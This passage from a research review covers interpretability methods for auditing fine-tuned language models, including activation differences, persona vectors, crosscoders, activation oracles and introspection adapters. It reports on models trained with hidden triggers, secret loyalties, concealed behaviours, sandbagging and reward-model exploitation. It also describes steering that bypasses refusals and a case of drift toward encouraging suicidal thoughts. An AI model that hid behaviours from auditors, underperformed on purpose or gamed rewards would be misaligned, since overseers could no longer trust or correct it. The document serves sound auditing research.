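| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The paper summarises this as more than twice the success at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times the success at identifying details. The second ratio has a denominator of 1%, so a few lucky guesses by the chat-only agent would have changed it a lot. The gap itself looks solid, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 in the agent's role and three grader models mostly agreed on the scores (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81).

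However, a grade of 2 is easy to reach. For the false-fact models, the agent only has to identify the rough topic. It scored a 3 when it described a model trained on false baking tips as tuned for technical culinary instruction. The grading rubric for these models gives credit for naming the topic and the implanted facts, but not for noticing that the facts are false.

The benefit also varied with the type of model. The agent identified the love of cats without sending any prompts. For the models trained on bad advice, the readings alone reliably revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of six cases. The guessing-game models talk openly about the game, so chat-only agents did very well on them and the readings could add less.

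In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues reran the test on three Qwen2.5-7B adapters trained on bad advice. The ADL agent averaged 3.55 without sending any prompts, compared with 1.80 for a chat-only agent that could send five. It did best on financial advice (4.20) and worst on medical advice (2.93). A grade of 3 means roughly that the agent named the topic and suspected something was wrong with the training, or noticed the misalignment without naming the topic. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports comparable grades on such models using a learned dictionary, without an agent that questions the models.

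### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards baking on every input.

They tested this by resetting the adapted model's activation to the base model's value along the average difference and leaving the rest of the activation alone. For example, if the base model's activation is (2, 1), the adapted model's is (8, 3) and the average difference points along the first coordinate, the edited activation is (2, 3). If the trace is overfitting, this edit should hurt the model on its fine-tuning data and help it elsewhere.

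In all three models tested, the edit raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents. In the Qwen and Llama models it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, as predicted. In Gemma 3 1B the loss on web text rose slightly, but similar edits along unrelated directions had about the same effect, so this result is weak evidence for or against the prediction. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that swapping any part of them back was disruptive.

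If the explanation is right, more varied training data should also leave a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the trace substantially. With 40,000, no agent's average grade was above 2, and with 80,000, steering produced text about as unrelated to the false facts as the model's normal replies. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 added samples reduced the trace to the background level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the other two models.

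For the models trained on bad advice, they mixed in ordinary chat data instead. This weakened the trace, though the agent still outperformed the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The mixing barely changed misalignment, which depended far more on whether the advice was medical, financial or sporting. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that an adapter has only a weak disposition.

Most of the 33 models were trained with LoRA, but when Minder and colleagues repeated some of the false-fact training with full fine-tuning, the trace was slightly stronger, so it is not an artefact of low-rank training. In a much harder test, they subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so that the difference also included everything the model had learned in chat training. The agent still identified the false-fact topics about as well as before.

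### Adapters trained on varied data

Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found no clear trace of ordinary chat training, apart from seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at one position in Qwen3 1.7B. They didn't have the companies' training data and used a public chat dataset instead, so they could have missed something.

Training of intermediate breadth left faint traces in three vision models, specialised in food, biomedical and satellite images. An agent given only the readings outperformed the chat-only agent, which could send 50 prompts. The agent with the readings lost most of this advantage when it could also send five prompts, because it often had the right idea and then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models.

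A persona adapter is unusual because its training prompts cover many topics while its replies all share one manner. If the overfitting explanation is right, the average difference for a sarcasm adapter should reflect sarcasm and hardly any topic. None of the 33 model organisms tests this prediction.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on examples of each of 24 traits, then averaged each model's activation differences over 50 neutral prompts. About 52% of the length of each average difference lay along one shared direction, which they interpret as the effect of fine-tuning in general. All 276 pairwise cosine similarities were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The shared direction alone would give two otherwise unrelated traits a cosine similarity of about 0.27.

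Even with the shared direction removed, traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, pointed no further apart than random pairs did. This doesn't settle whether opposite traits have opposite directions. The list of opposites came from a statistical analysis of the models' behaviour rather than from training the same trait up and down. The models also learned from examples alone, whereas *Persona Cartography* trained its Big Five adapters on preference pairs and found that their weight differences did point in opposing directions.

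The average activation difference between a trait adapter and the base model thus includes a lot that is unrelated to the trait. Comparing the trait adapter with a control adapter instead would remove much of it.

### Persona vectors

ADL makes no assumption about what has changed. The alternative is to choose a trait in advance and measure how far the adapted model has moved towards it. Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with persona vectors, which are the steering vectors described in the background section (average activation with the trait minus average activation without it). Lambert notes that making one requires only a plain-language description of the trait.

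To measure an adapter with a persona vector v, a researcher projects the average activation difference onto it:

shift along v = (average difference · v) / length of v

Suppose the trait vector v is (3, 4). If the average difference is (2, 1), the shift is (6 + 4)/5, or 2 units towards the trait. If the average difference is (4, −3), the shift is zero because the difference is at right angles to v. The adapter has still changed the activations more in this second case.

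Chen and colleagues found that shifts along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much fine-tuning changed that trait in the model's behaviour, including unintended changes, such as a model becoming malicious after training on flawed data. This correlation should be compared with those for other traits' vectors, because traits often change together. If training on bad medical advice makes a model both more malicious and more prone to invent facts, a shift along the "evil" vector will also predict the increase in invented facts.

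They also use the vectors to screen data before training on it. They run the base model on each training reply and on its own reply to the same prompt, then compare the activations along the vector. If the training replies average 6 units along the sycophancy vector and the model's own replies average 2, training on that data will probably make the model more sycophantic. The comparison matters because a question about war, for instance, might produce a high reading on "evil" whatever the answer.

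*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, gives a simple explanation of why this works. If a LoRA adapter adds a constant vector along an existing persona direction, fine-tuning is the same as steering. Real adapters usually fit this explanation less closely. For example, Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter wrote a vector almost perpendicular to the misalignment direction and had much of its effect in later layers, so the result can depend heavily on the layer at which a researcher measures the shift.

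Taking the vector from the shared base model puts every adapter on the same scale, provided that the direction still represents the same trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it does. For the four traits tested, persona vectors from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished chat model. An adapter usually changes a model far less than the rest of pretraining and post-training do.

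### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors measure one trait at a time. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main way in which whole characters differ. They had three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from lawyer and teacher to ghost and swarm. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five system prompts. They computed a vector for each role by averaging the activations over only the replies in which the model had taken on the role, then applied principal component analysis to these vectors.

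The strongest component was very similar in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' default assistant character was also close to the first end, while on the next nine components it was nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined a direction directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

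Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to drop their identity as an AI and take on the character in the prompt. Steering further often made them mystical and theatrical. Models also moved along the axis during conversations. Coding and practical questions kept them near the assistant end, whereas emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures with activation capping along the axis, and report no loss of ability.

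One could use the same axis to rank adapters by how far they move a model from its usual character, but a large movement wouldn't mean that the new character is harmful. In Llama, the traits least like the default assistant include "petty" but also "sarcastic" and "flippant", and in Qwen the least similar roles include the poet and the comedian, so a poetry adapter and a malicious one could end up at the same point on the axis.

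The axis also leaves out most of the variation between activations. Even together, the components of the role analysis explained only 19% to 34% of this variation in ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

### An audit of 53 traits

A chosen direction is useful only if the researcher can extract it and the model has room to move along it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, checked this for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They extracted a persona vector for each trait, steered with it at increasing strength, and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100. They then sorted the traits into three groups:

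- **Expressed** ("natural"): the score is at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Latent** ("steerable"): the score starts below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Resistant** ("intractable"): the score starts below 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points, or the researchers can't extract a usable vector at all.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: expressed / latent / resistant | gpt-oss-20b: expressed / latent / resistant |
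|---|---|---|
| 17 of a clinician, such as empathy | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| 19 general, such as sarcasm | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| 8 of a primary-school teacher, such as patience | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| 9 of an agent, such as resourcefulness | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The models' defaults agreed well with a psychologist's judgement. The psychologist, who hadn't seen the results, marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, and six of those seven were the ones both models expressed by default. None of the ten undesirable traits appeared by default, but steering could bring out most of them, including premature reassurance and excessive intimacy with the patient.

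Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from a model's defaults. The scale's upper limit of 100 may explain part of this, since a trait that already scores 95 can gain only 5 points. They didn't compare the persona vectors with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gains could come from adding any vector that large. gpt-oss-20b was both the judge and one of the two models tested.

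Zeng and colleagues' most instructive case is "evil" in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil replies when the system prompt asked for them, so there were no activations from evil replies to use in the subtraction. They then extracted the vector from a public fine-tune of the same model that did comply, and added it to the original. The average evil score reached 62, with a standard deviation of 44, which suggests that many replies were either extremely evil or not evil at all. Some of the remaining refusals appeared partway through the model's written reasoning, when it detected that it was heading towards harmful content.

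So an adapter could move the model along a direction even when a researcher can't extract that direction from the base model. An auditor who extracted vectors from gpt-oss-20b alone would have had none for "evil", presumably one of the first traits they would want to check.

### Open search and chosen directions

ADL can reveal a topic that nobody suspected, but it is much better at finding the topic of the training data than at showing what the model learned to do with it. "Stocks" and "investments" would also be likely top tokens for an adapter trained on careful financial advice. A persona vector measures character more directly, but only for a trait the researcher has thought of. If an adapter's average difference is (0.5, 6) and the "evil" vector points along the first coordinate, the reading is 0.5, which misses the much larger change along the second.

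Both methods could miss some adapters. AuditBench, for example, includes models with a secret geopolitical loyalty. If the loyalty affects the activations only when a conversation turns to politics, the average difference on random web text will contain little of it. A researcher with vectors for evil and sycophancy also has no reason to make one for loyalty to a particular country.

The choice of text can affect the size of the activation differences. In 80 guessing-game models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the squared distance fine-tuning had moved the activations was about three to five times as large on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. An auditor can therefore start with neutral text and, if "stocks" comes up in the results, repeat the comparison on questions about money, adding persona vectors for recklessness and dishonesty.

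## Learned dictionaries and models that describe the difference

An average activation difference combines everything that training changed into one vector. If an adapter makes a model talk more about money and refuse less often, the average mixes the two changes. A learned dictionary can help separate them because it splits each activation into a few parts that a person can inspect one at a time. Researchers have also trained models to describe in words what training changed.

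### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A model seems to represent many more concepts than its activations have coordinates. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction, since any one passage involves only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each dictionary entry's direction by its strength and adds the results:

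activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here f₁ is the strength of entry 1 and d₁ is its direction. (Papers also call the entries features or latents.) Training minimises this loss:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term is an L1 sparsity penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of entries, and no single entry would mean much. Researchers interpret an entry by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and by steering the model with its direction, as OpenAI did with its persona features.

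Separate dictionaries for a base model and an adapted model are hard to compare, because entry 500 in one has no particular relation to entry 500 in the other. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a single dictionary for both models. Both read the same text, and the encoder converts their two activations into one list of strengths. Each entry has two directions, one for each model. A tiny crosscoder might have three entries:

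| Entry | Direction in the base model | Direction in the adapted model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | Shared |
| Refusing | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | Adapted model only |
| Web-page menus | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Base model only |

For a request to poison a cake, the strengths might be 1, 2 and 0. The crosscoder then reconstructs the base model's activation as (2, 0) and the adapted model's as (2, 0) + 2 · (0, 3), or (2, 6).

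A score based on the lengths of the two directions decides the class:

score = ½ · (1 + (length in adapted model − length in base model) / longer of the two)

The three entries score 0.5, 1 and 0. Researchers usually treat entries above 0.9 as specific to the fine-tuned model.

### How a shared concept can look new

The original crosscoder's L1 penalty multiplies each entry's strength by the combined length of its two directions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that this penalty can make a concept look specific to the fine-tuned model even when both models have it.

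One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the base model, which gives a score of 0.8. If the penalty shortens both directions by 0.4, the lengths become 0.6 and 0, and the score rises to 1.

The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two entries. One entry with length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two entries, one for each model, add (1 + 0) + (0 + 1), which is also 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared entry. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly model-specific entries that pointed in almost the same direction.

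They replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of text. This rule doesn't penalize length, and a split concept now uses up two of the limited places. To check the results, they divided each "new" direction's presence in the base model's activations by its presence in the fine-tuned model's. In the table, an entry counts as false if this ratio was above 0.6.

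| Models compared | "New" entries with L1 | False | "New" entries with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

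Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring entries from each Gemma crosscoder and kept those with a ratio below 0.2. This left 301 BatchTopK entries and only 13 L1 entries, so the drop from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that BatchTopK finds less.

Many of the surviving entries have a clear meaning. Several relate to different reasons for refusing, such as a request for harmful instructions or a remark based on a stereotype. Another is active when the user states something false. One is active on questions about personal experience, and was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" About 40% of the entries are active mainly on the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

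Minder and colleagues tested how much of the chat model's behaviour the whole dictionary captures. They took the pretrained model's activations, replaced the part that the crosscoder could reconstruct with its reconstruction of the chat model's activations, and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. With all the entries, including the shared ones, this closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. Adding only the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries closed 50% of the gap near the start. Over whole responses, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its entries did. A list of chat-only entries therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed.

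Even a correctly classified entry may not be a new concept. The crosscoder can't distinguish a direction that fine-tuning created from an old one that the model now uses on different texts. A sarcasm adapter could easily produce a "new" entry for sarcasm, although the base model's pretraining data must have contained a great deal of it.

### Crosscoders for narrow adapters

BatchTopK found no new entries in the two more specialised models. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and the change from a narrow adapter is a tiny part of those activations. If about 100 entries can be active at each token, nearly all of them will be used for things both models represent, such as grammar and topic.

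*Delta-Crosscoder* changes the training in three ways. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for entries that the models don't share, and allows only a few of these to be active at once. It also adds a term to the loss:

delta loss = ‖(adapted activation − base activation) − difference predicted by the non-shared entries‖²

The shared entries can't lower this term, so the reserved entries have to account for the change. Finally, the training text includes 200,000 prompts, half with the base model's answers and half with the adapted model's. Both models read all of these answers, and the two sets of answers are likely to differ wherever fine-tuning has changed behaviour.

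The researchers tested this on ten model organisms, including models trained on bad advice and models trained on false facts. They steered each model with its three highest-scoring entries, and in all ten models at least one entry changed the relevant behaviour. An earlier crosscoder design with designated shared entries succeeded on six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

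In the models trained on bad advice, one dictionary entry controlled misalignment and another controlled refusal. Adding the refusal entry's direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with jailbreaks. So training on bad advice had also affected refusals. Steering the base model with the misalignment entry's direction made it misaligned too, so this non-shared entry apparently represented a behaviour the base model was already capable of.

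The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but this figure includes models where the method found nothing useful, and those are misses. In most cases, only the top entry of the three had a systematic effect, so an auditor who trusted all three without steering would often be wrong. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no entries that stood out. This is a reasonable basic check, but a control adapter would be a harder test.

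### Do LoRA adapters need their own dictionaries?

Training a crosscoder for every adapter takes a lot of compute, and good dictionaries already exist for some base models. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether such a dictionary works on adapters, using Gemma 2 9B and four adapters with ranks from 4 to 32, trained on general instructions. When Google's published dictionary for the base model was applied to the activation differences, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference itself, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero every time. Dictionaries trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on new text.

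Prasanth K suggests that adapters use structure that the base dictionary doesn't fully capture, and that safety audits could miss it. That may be true, but a poor fit between the dictionary and its input explains the results at least as well. The dictionary learned to reconstruct whole activations, and its constant term reflects their average. Subtracting one activation from another should cancel this constant, but the decoder still adds it. This would distort small differences most, and the error was worst at the earliest layer tested, where the differences were smallest.

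The adapter-specific dictionaries also have a constant term, which can store the shared component of the adapter's effect. In the adapters that Gröger and colleagues studied, activation differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 to 0.91 with their mean, so a single direction would leave a relative error of only about 0.41 to 0.54. Much of these dictionaries' advantage could therefore come from learning one average shift.

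The directions themselves are weak evidence of new concepts. For each entry in the new dictionaries, Prasanth K found the most similar of the base dictionary's 16,384 entries. The median cosine similarity was about 0.066. The best match among 16,384 random directions in this space would have about the same median, so the typical new entry looks random relative to the base dictionary, perhaps because it hardly moved from its random starting values during training. Prasanth K compares the median with roughly zero for random vectors, but that baseline applies to a single random pair, not to the best of 16,384 matches.

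The adapters also gave the same answers as the base model on test prompts, so there was no change in behaviour for a new concept to explain. A fairer test would reconstruct each model's whole activation with the base dictionary and then subtract one reconstruction from the other, which cancels the constant. It would also compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model, to show how much they differ without any adapter.

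### Single neurons as the unit

All of these problems come from having to train a dictionary. In late 2026, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata and researchers at Anthropic argued that single neurons, the intermediate numbers that a feed-forward network computes, may serve as units of analysis. This contrasts with the standard view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts.

If this is right, researchers could compare adapters by listing the neurons whose activity changed. Every adapter on the same base model has the same neurons, and there is no sparsity penalty to create false differences. Researchers would still have to check that an adapter hasn't changed what a neuron responds to.

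### Activation oracles

Someone still has to interpret a list of dictionary entries or neurons. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by training LoRA adapters on four models. They insert activations from the model under study at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and the oracle answers in ordinary language.

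The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that used a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it. All the activations came from the original models, so the oracle had not been trained on activations from any of the fine-tuned models in the tests.

Twenty of those models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, the oracles for open models correctly answered questions about that person, such as what their favourite food was, about 14% of the time. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. With activation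 differences from models trained on bad advice, an auditing agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with the Activation Difference Lens. A score of 2 means that the agent identified little more than the topic.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and are not trained to express uncertainty. An oracle asked for a secret word will usually give one, so most of the other 79% of answers presumably named the wrong word. The method also rescales every inserted vector to a standard length, so a negligible activation difference enters the prompt as strongly as a large one, and its length no longer indicates that almost nothing changed.

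Another difficulty, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Tests on secrets that appear only in the model's weights mostly avoid this problem. Training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations isn't necessarily more reliable, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

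### Adapters that make a model report what it learned

Adding a second adapter to a fine-tuned model can let it describe what it learned, without a separate oracle. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made a model bring up one topic when a secret code appeared in the prompt. They trained a single reporting adapter on 4,660 of these, so that a model with the reporting adapter and one of the topic adapters would name the topic when asked, and kept the other 100 for testing.

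With Qwen3-4B, the reports on the unseen adapters scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model. The reporting adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. A second reporting adapter, trained on models that had learned news stories, scored 4.22 for summarising unseen stories.

The reports failed when the type of training changed. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, both close to the minimum of 1, so nearly all of the reports must have been false. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code, and these got 0 out of 100 right for each of five base models. The researchers suggest that recognising a code is much easier than working out which code a model would recognise, just as it is easier to check a password than to recover it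 from its encrypted form.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training data. They built nearly 700 model organisms in eight categories, including harmful role-play, hidden triggers and harmless quirks, though their main adapter used only six. After supervised training, they added a round of DPO that favoured accurate reports over invented ones.

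They tested it on the 56 models in AuditBench, which were trained not to confess. An auditing agent with the introspection adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses per model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

A very small adapter can produce some of this effect. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. As with shift adapters, this suggests that the model already represents much of the information and that training mainly brings it out.

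In all these studies, researchers chose a behaviour, trained it in, and then taught a model to report it. Side effects are harder to report because nobody knows in advance what they will be. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 public fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. They measured how much more or less readily each model complied with 13 categories of harmful requests than its base model did, and trained adapters to describe these changes.

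The adapters could also describe changes in unseen models and unseen categories. An adapter that received the base model's computation and the fine-tuning change as separate inputs did better on average than the usual kind, which adds its output to those of the base model and the fine-tuning change. But the final judgement of "safer" or "riskier" came mainly from the base model's late layers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model read the change directly.

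### Checking a description

A reporting adapter learns both how to read a model and what reports usually contain, so a fluent answer may come from either. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two models that had learned to sandbag (underperform on purpose) for a UK government exercise. One typical report described a model that would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password. Neither model behaved that way, but passwords and specific subjects were features of the adapter's training data.

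If we count any claim of sandbagging as correct, the adapter was right in 33.0% of responses from these two models. It also claimed sandbagging in 15.8% of responses from similar models that didn't sandbag. Suppose an auditor takes one response from each of 1,000 models, of which 100 sandbag. At these rates, the adapter would flag 33 of the sandbaggers and about 142 of the others, so fewer than one in five flagged models would be sandbagging. Taking more responses from each model helps only if the auditor knows how often the adapter claims sandbagging in harmless models, and Shenoy and colleagues had no suitable harmless models to test.

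With the adapter applied, the unmodified base model often reported behaviours from the adapter's training set. Including a category of harmless role-play in the training examples lowered the rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it made the adapter more likely to report harmless behaviour.

A model's description of its own behaviour is best treated as a hypothesis. If a model reports that it adds mistakes when asked to correct spelling, a researcher can give the same passages to the adapted model, the base model and a model with a control adapter, and count the mistakes. It also helps to ask the control model for a report, because a claim that appears in both reports probably doesn't concern the target disposition.

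Accurate reports of behaviour can still leave out the goal behind it. Shenoy and colleagues also examined a model that had learned 52 ways of exploiting the biases of reward models, all in pursuit of a higher score. The model reported 16 of them with the introspection adapter and 2 without the adapter, but it never reported that it was pursuing a high score.

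## From an internal difference to a claim about values

A model that reports its tricks but not the goal behind them is an example of a wider problem. Tools for comparing adapted models can find a difference, and a researcher then has to argue from the difference to a value. The argument usually has this form:

1. Two models differ along some direction in their activations.
2. The training target produced the difference, and not the training procedure or the random seed.
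3. The direction causes the difference in behaviour.
4. The direction represents the same thing in new situations.
5. So the model has acquired the value.

Suppose three adapters make the same base model equally honest on every training prompt. With the rule adapter, the model treats honesty as a rule. With the approval adapter, it says whatever it expects people to approve of, which in training was always the truth. With the topic adapter, it is honest only about subjects like those in the training data, such as medicine and money. The three would behave differently elsewhere:

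| Test situation | Rule adapter | Approval adapter | Topic adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topic, user wants the truth | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Familiar topic, user wants a comforting lie | Honest | Lies | Honest |
| New topic, user wants the truth | Honest | Honest | Like the base model |
| New topic, user wants a comforting lie | Honest | Lies | Like the base model |

If training covered only the top row, testing with more prompts of that kind would never distinguish the adapters. Comparing outputs can distinguish them, but only if someone thinks to test the other rows. The test also has to look like ordinary use, because the model with the approval adapter may tell the truth to get the tester's approval if it detects a test of honesty.

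Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a written charter that never mentions cost or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction training, they gave both models the same LoRA training on 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice.

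When the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The adapter data were identical, so they can't have determined the motive. (These two models had different earlier training, whereas the three honest adapters share a base.)

Replacing only 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive lowered those rates to 13% and 46%. Yet in ordinary conversation the altered charter model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Most conditions used a single random seed, but the fall from 90% to 13% is large.

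### Did the training target produce the difference?

Any two adapters with different weights will differ along some direction on some text, so finding such a direction proves little. The finding means more if the researcher chooses the direction on one set of prompts and tests it on another. The gap between the rule and approval adapters should also be larger than the gap between two rule adapters trained with different seeds.

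Even a reliable difference may come from the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tested how easily activation oracles, steering and two token-reading methods could reveal the quirk.

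The results varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. When the researchers generated new training data for the submarine quirk, the quirk became harder to detect, even when the model showed it just as strongly. Mixing in unrelated data, which had weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' models, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell in two, rose in two and barely changed in four.

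Szablewski and colleagues also trained student models on the outputs of the quirky models, using a different base model for the students to avoid subliminal learning. An investigator with an activation oracle was right 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models and 16.3% on their students. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%. One explanation they suggest is that artificial training text leaves its own traces, which students don't pick up from a teacher's ordinary replies.

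If someone trained the rule adapter with DPO and the approval adapter by imitation, a tool that can read only one of them may have detected the training method rather than a difference in disposition. Failing to find an honesty direction also wouldn't show that an adapter left honesty unchanged.

Researchers can best answer this objection by holding the method constant. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the interpretability scores barely changed, so the differences between methods weren't just noise. But they repeated the training for only this one quirk, which was already hard to detect, and all their models had about one billion parameters.

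A good test would train each of the three honest adapters several times with the same method, rank and initial values, alongside a control adapter, and then repeat everything with a second method. A difference that appeared under both methods but not in the control would probably come from the target.

Comparing the adapters' weights could help a little. If the adapters started from the same random initialisation, the rule adapters might form one cluster and the approval adapters another, but the geometry of the clusters would not show which was which. The average activation difference on neutral web text would probably help no more. It might reveal the topics of medicine and money for all three adapters, because all three learned from examples about them.

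### Representing a moral concept and being moved by it

A model can represent honesty without being honest. Con artists do this too, since they need an accurate idea of what an honest answer would be. Finding the concept of honesty in a model's activations doesn't show that it influences the model's choices.

Researchers often look for concepts in a model with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained probes on six models for five kinds of moral judgement, based on duty, consequences, virtue, justice and common sense. In Llama 3.3 70B, the virtue probe was 95% accurate on virtue questions, and the consequences probe was 84% accurate on consequences questions. The duty probe still got 67% of virtue questions right, but the common-sense probe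 got 51% of justice questions right, about what guessing would give. The researchers concluded that models don't reduce ethics to one scale from good to bad.

They also measured how strongly the duty and consequences probes disagreed:

conflict = |p_duty − p_cons| × the smaller of the two confidences

A probe that predicts probability p has confidence 2·|p − 0.5|. If the two probes predict 0.9 and 0.2, their confidences are 0.8 and 0.6. The conflict is the difference between the probabilities, 0.7, multiplied by 0.6, which gives 0.42. In Mistral 7B, high-conflict questions tended to get less consistent answers (a correlation of 0.36).

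Xu and colleagues then reported further checks that weakened much of this. The probes' predictions changed when they reworded the scenarios, so the probes were partly detecting the benchmark's phrasing. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B but didn't make its ethical judgements more accurate. They also hadn't controlled for question difficulty, which could cause both disagreement between probes and inconsistent answers.

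They still consider the pattern of transfer between probes robust. I'm less sure. If probes depend on phrasing, a common-sense probe might fail on justice questions only because the benchmark words them differently.

Yu, Yi and colleagues had more success with steering in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026). They used Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They made a steering vector for each foundation by contrasting scenarios about it with others, such as breaches of social convention, and tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

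All five directions separated the posts in all seven pretrained models, before any assistant training. Some of the separation may be slight, because the paper shows only that a direction ranks a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time. Still, an honest adapter's "honesty direction" may well have existed in the model before the adapter was trained. Assistant training strengthened some of the moral directions and weakened others, depending on the model family.

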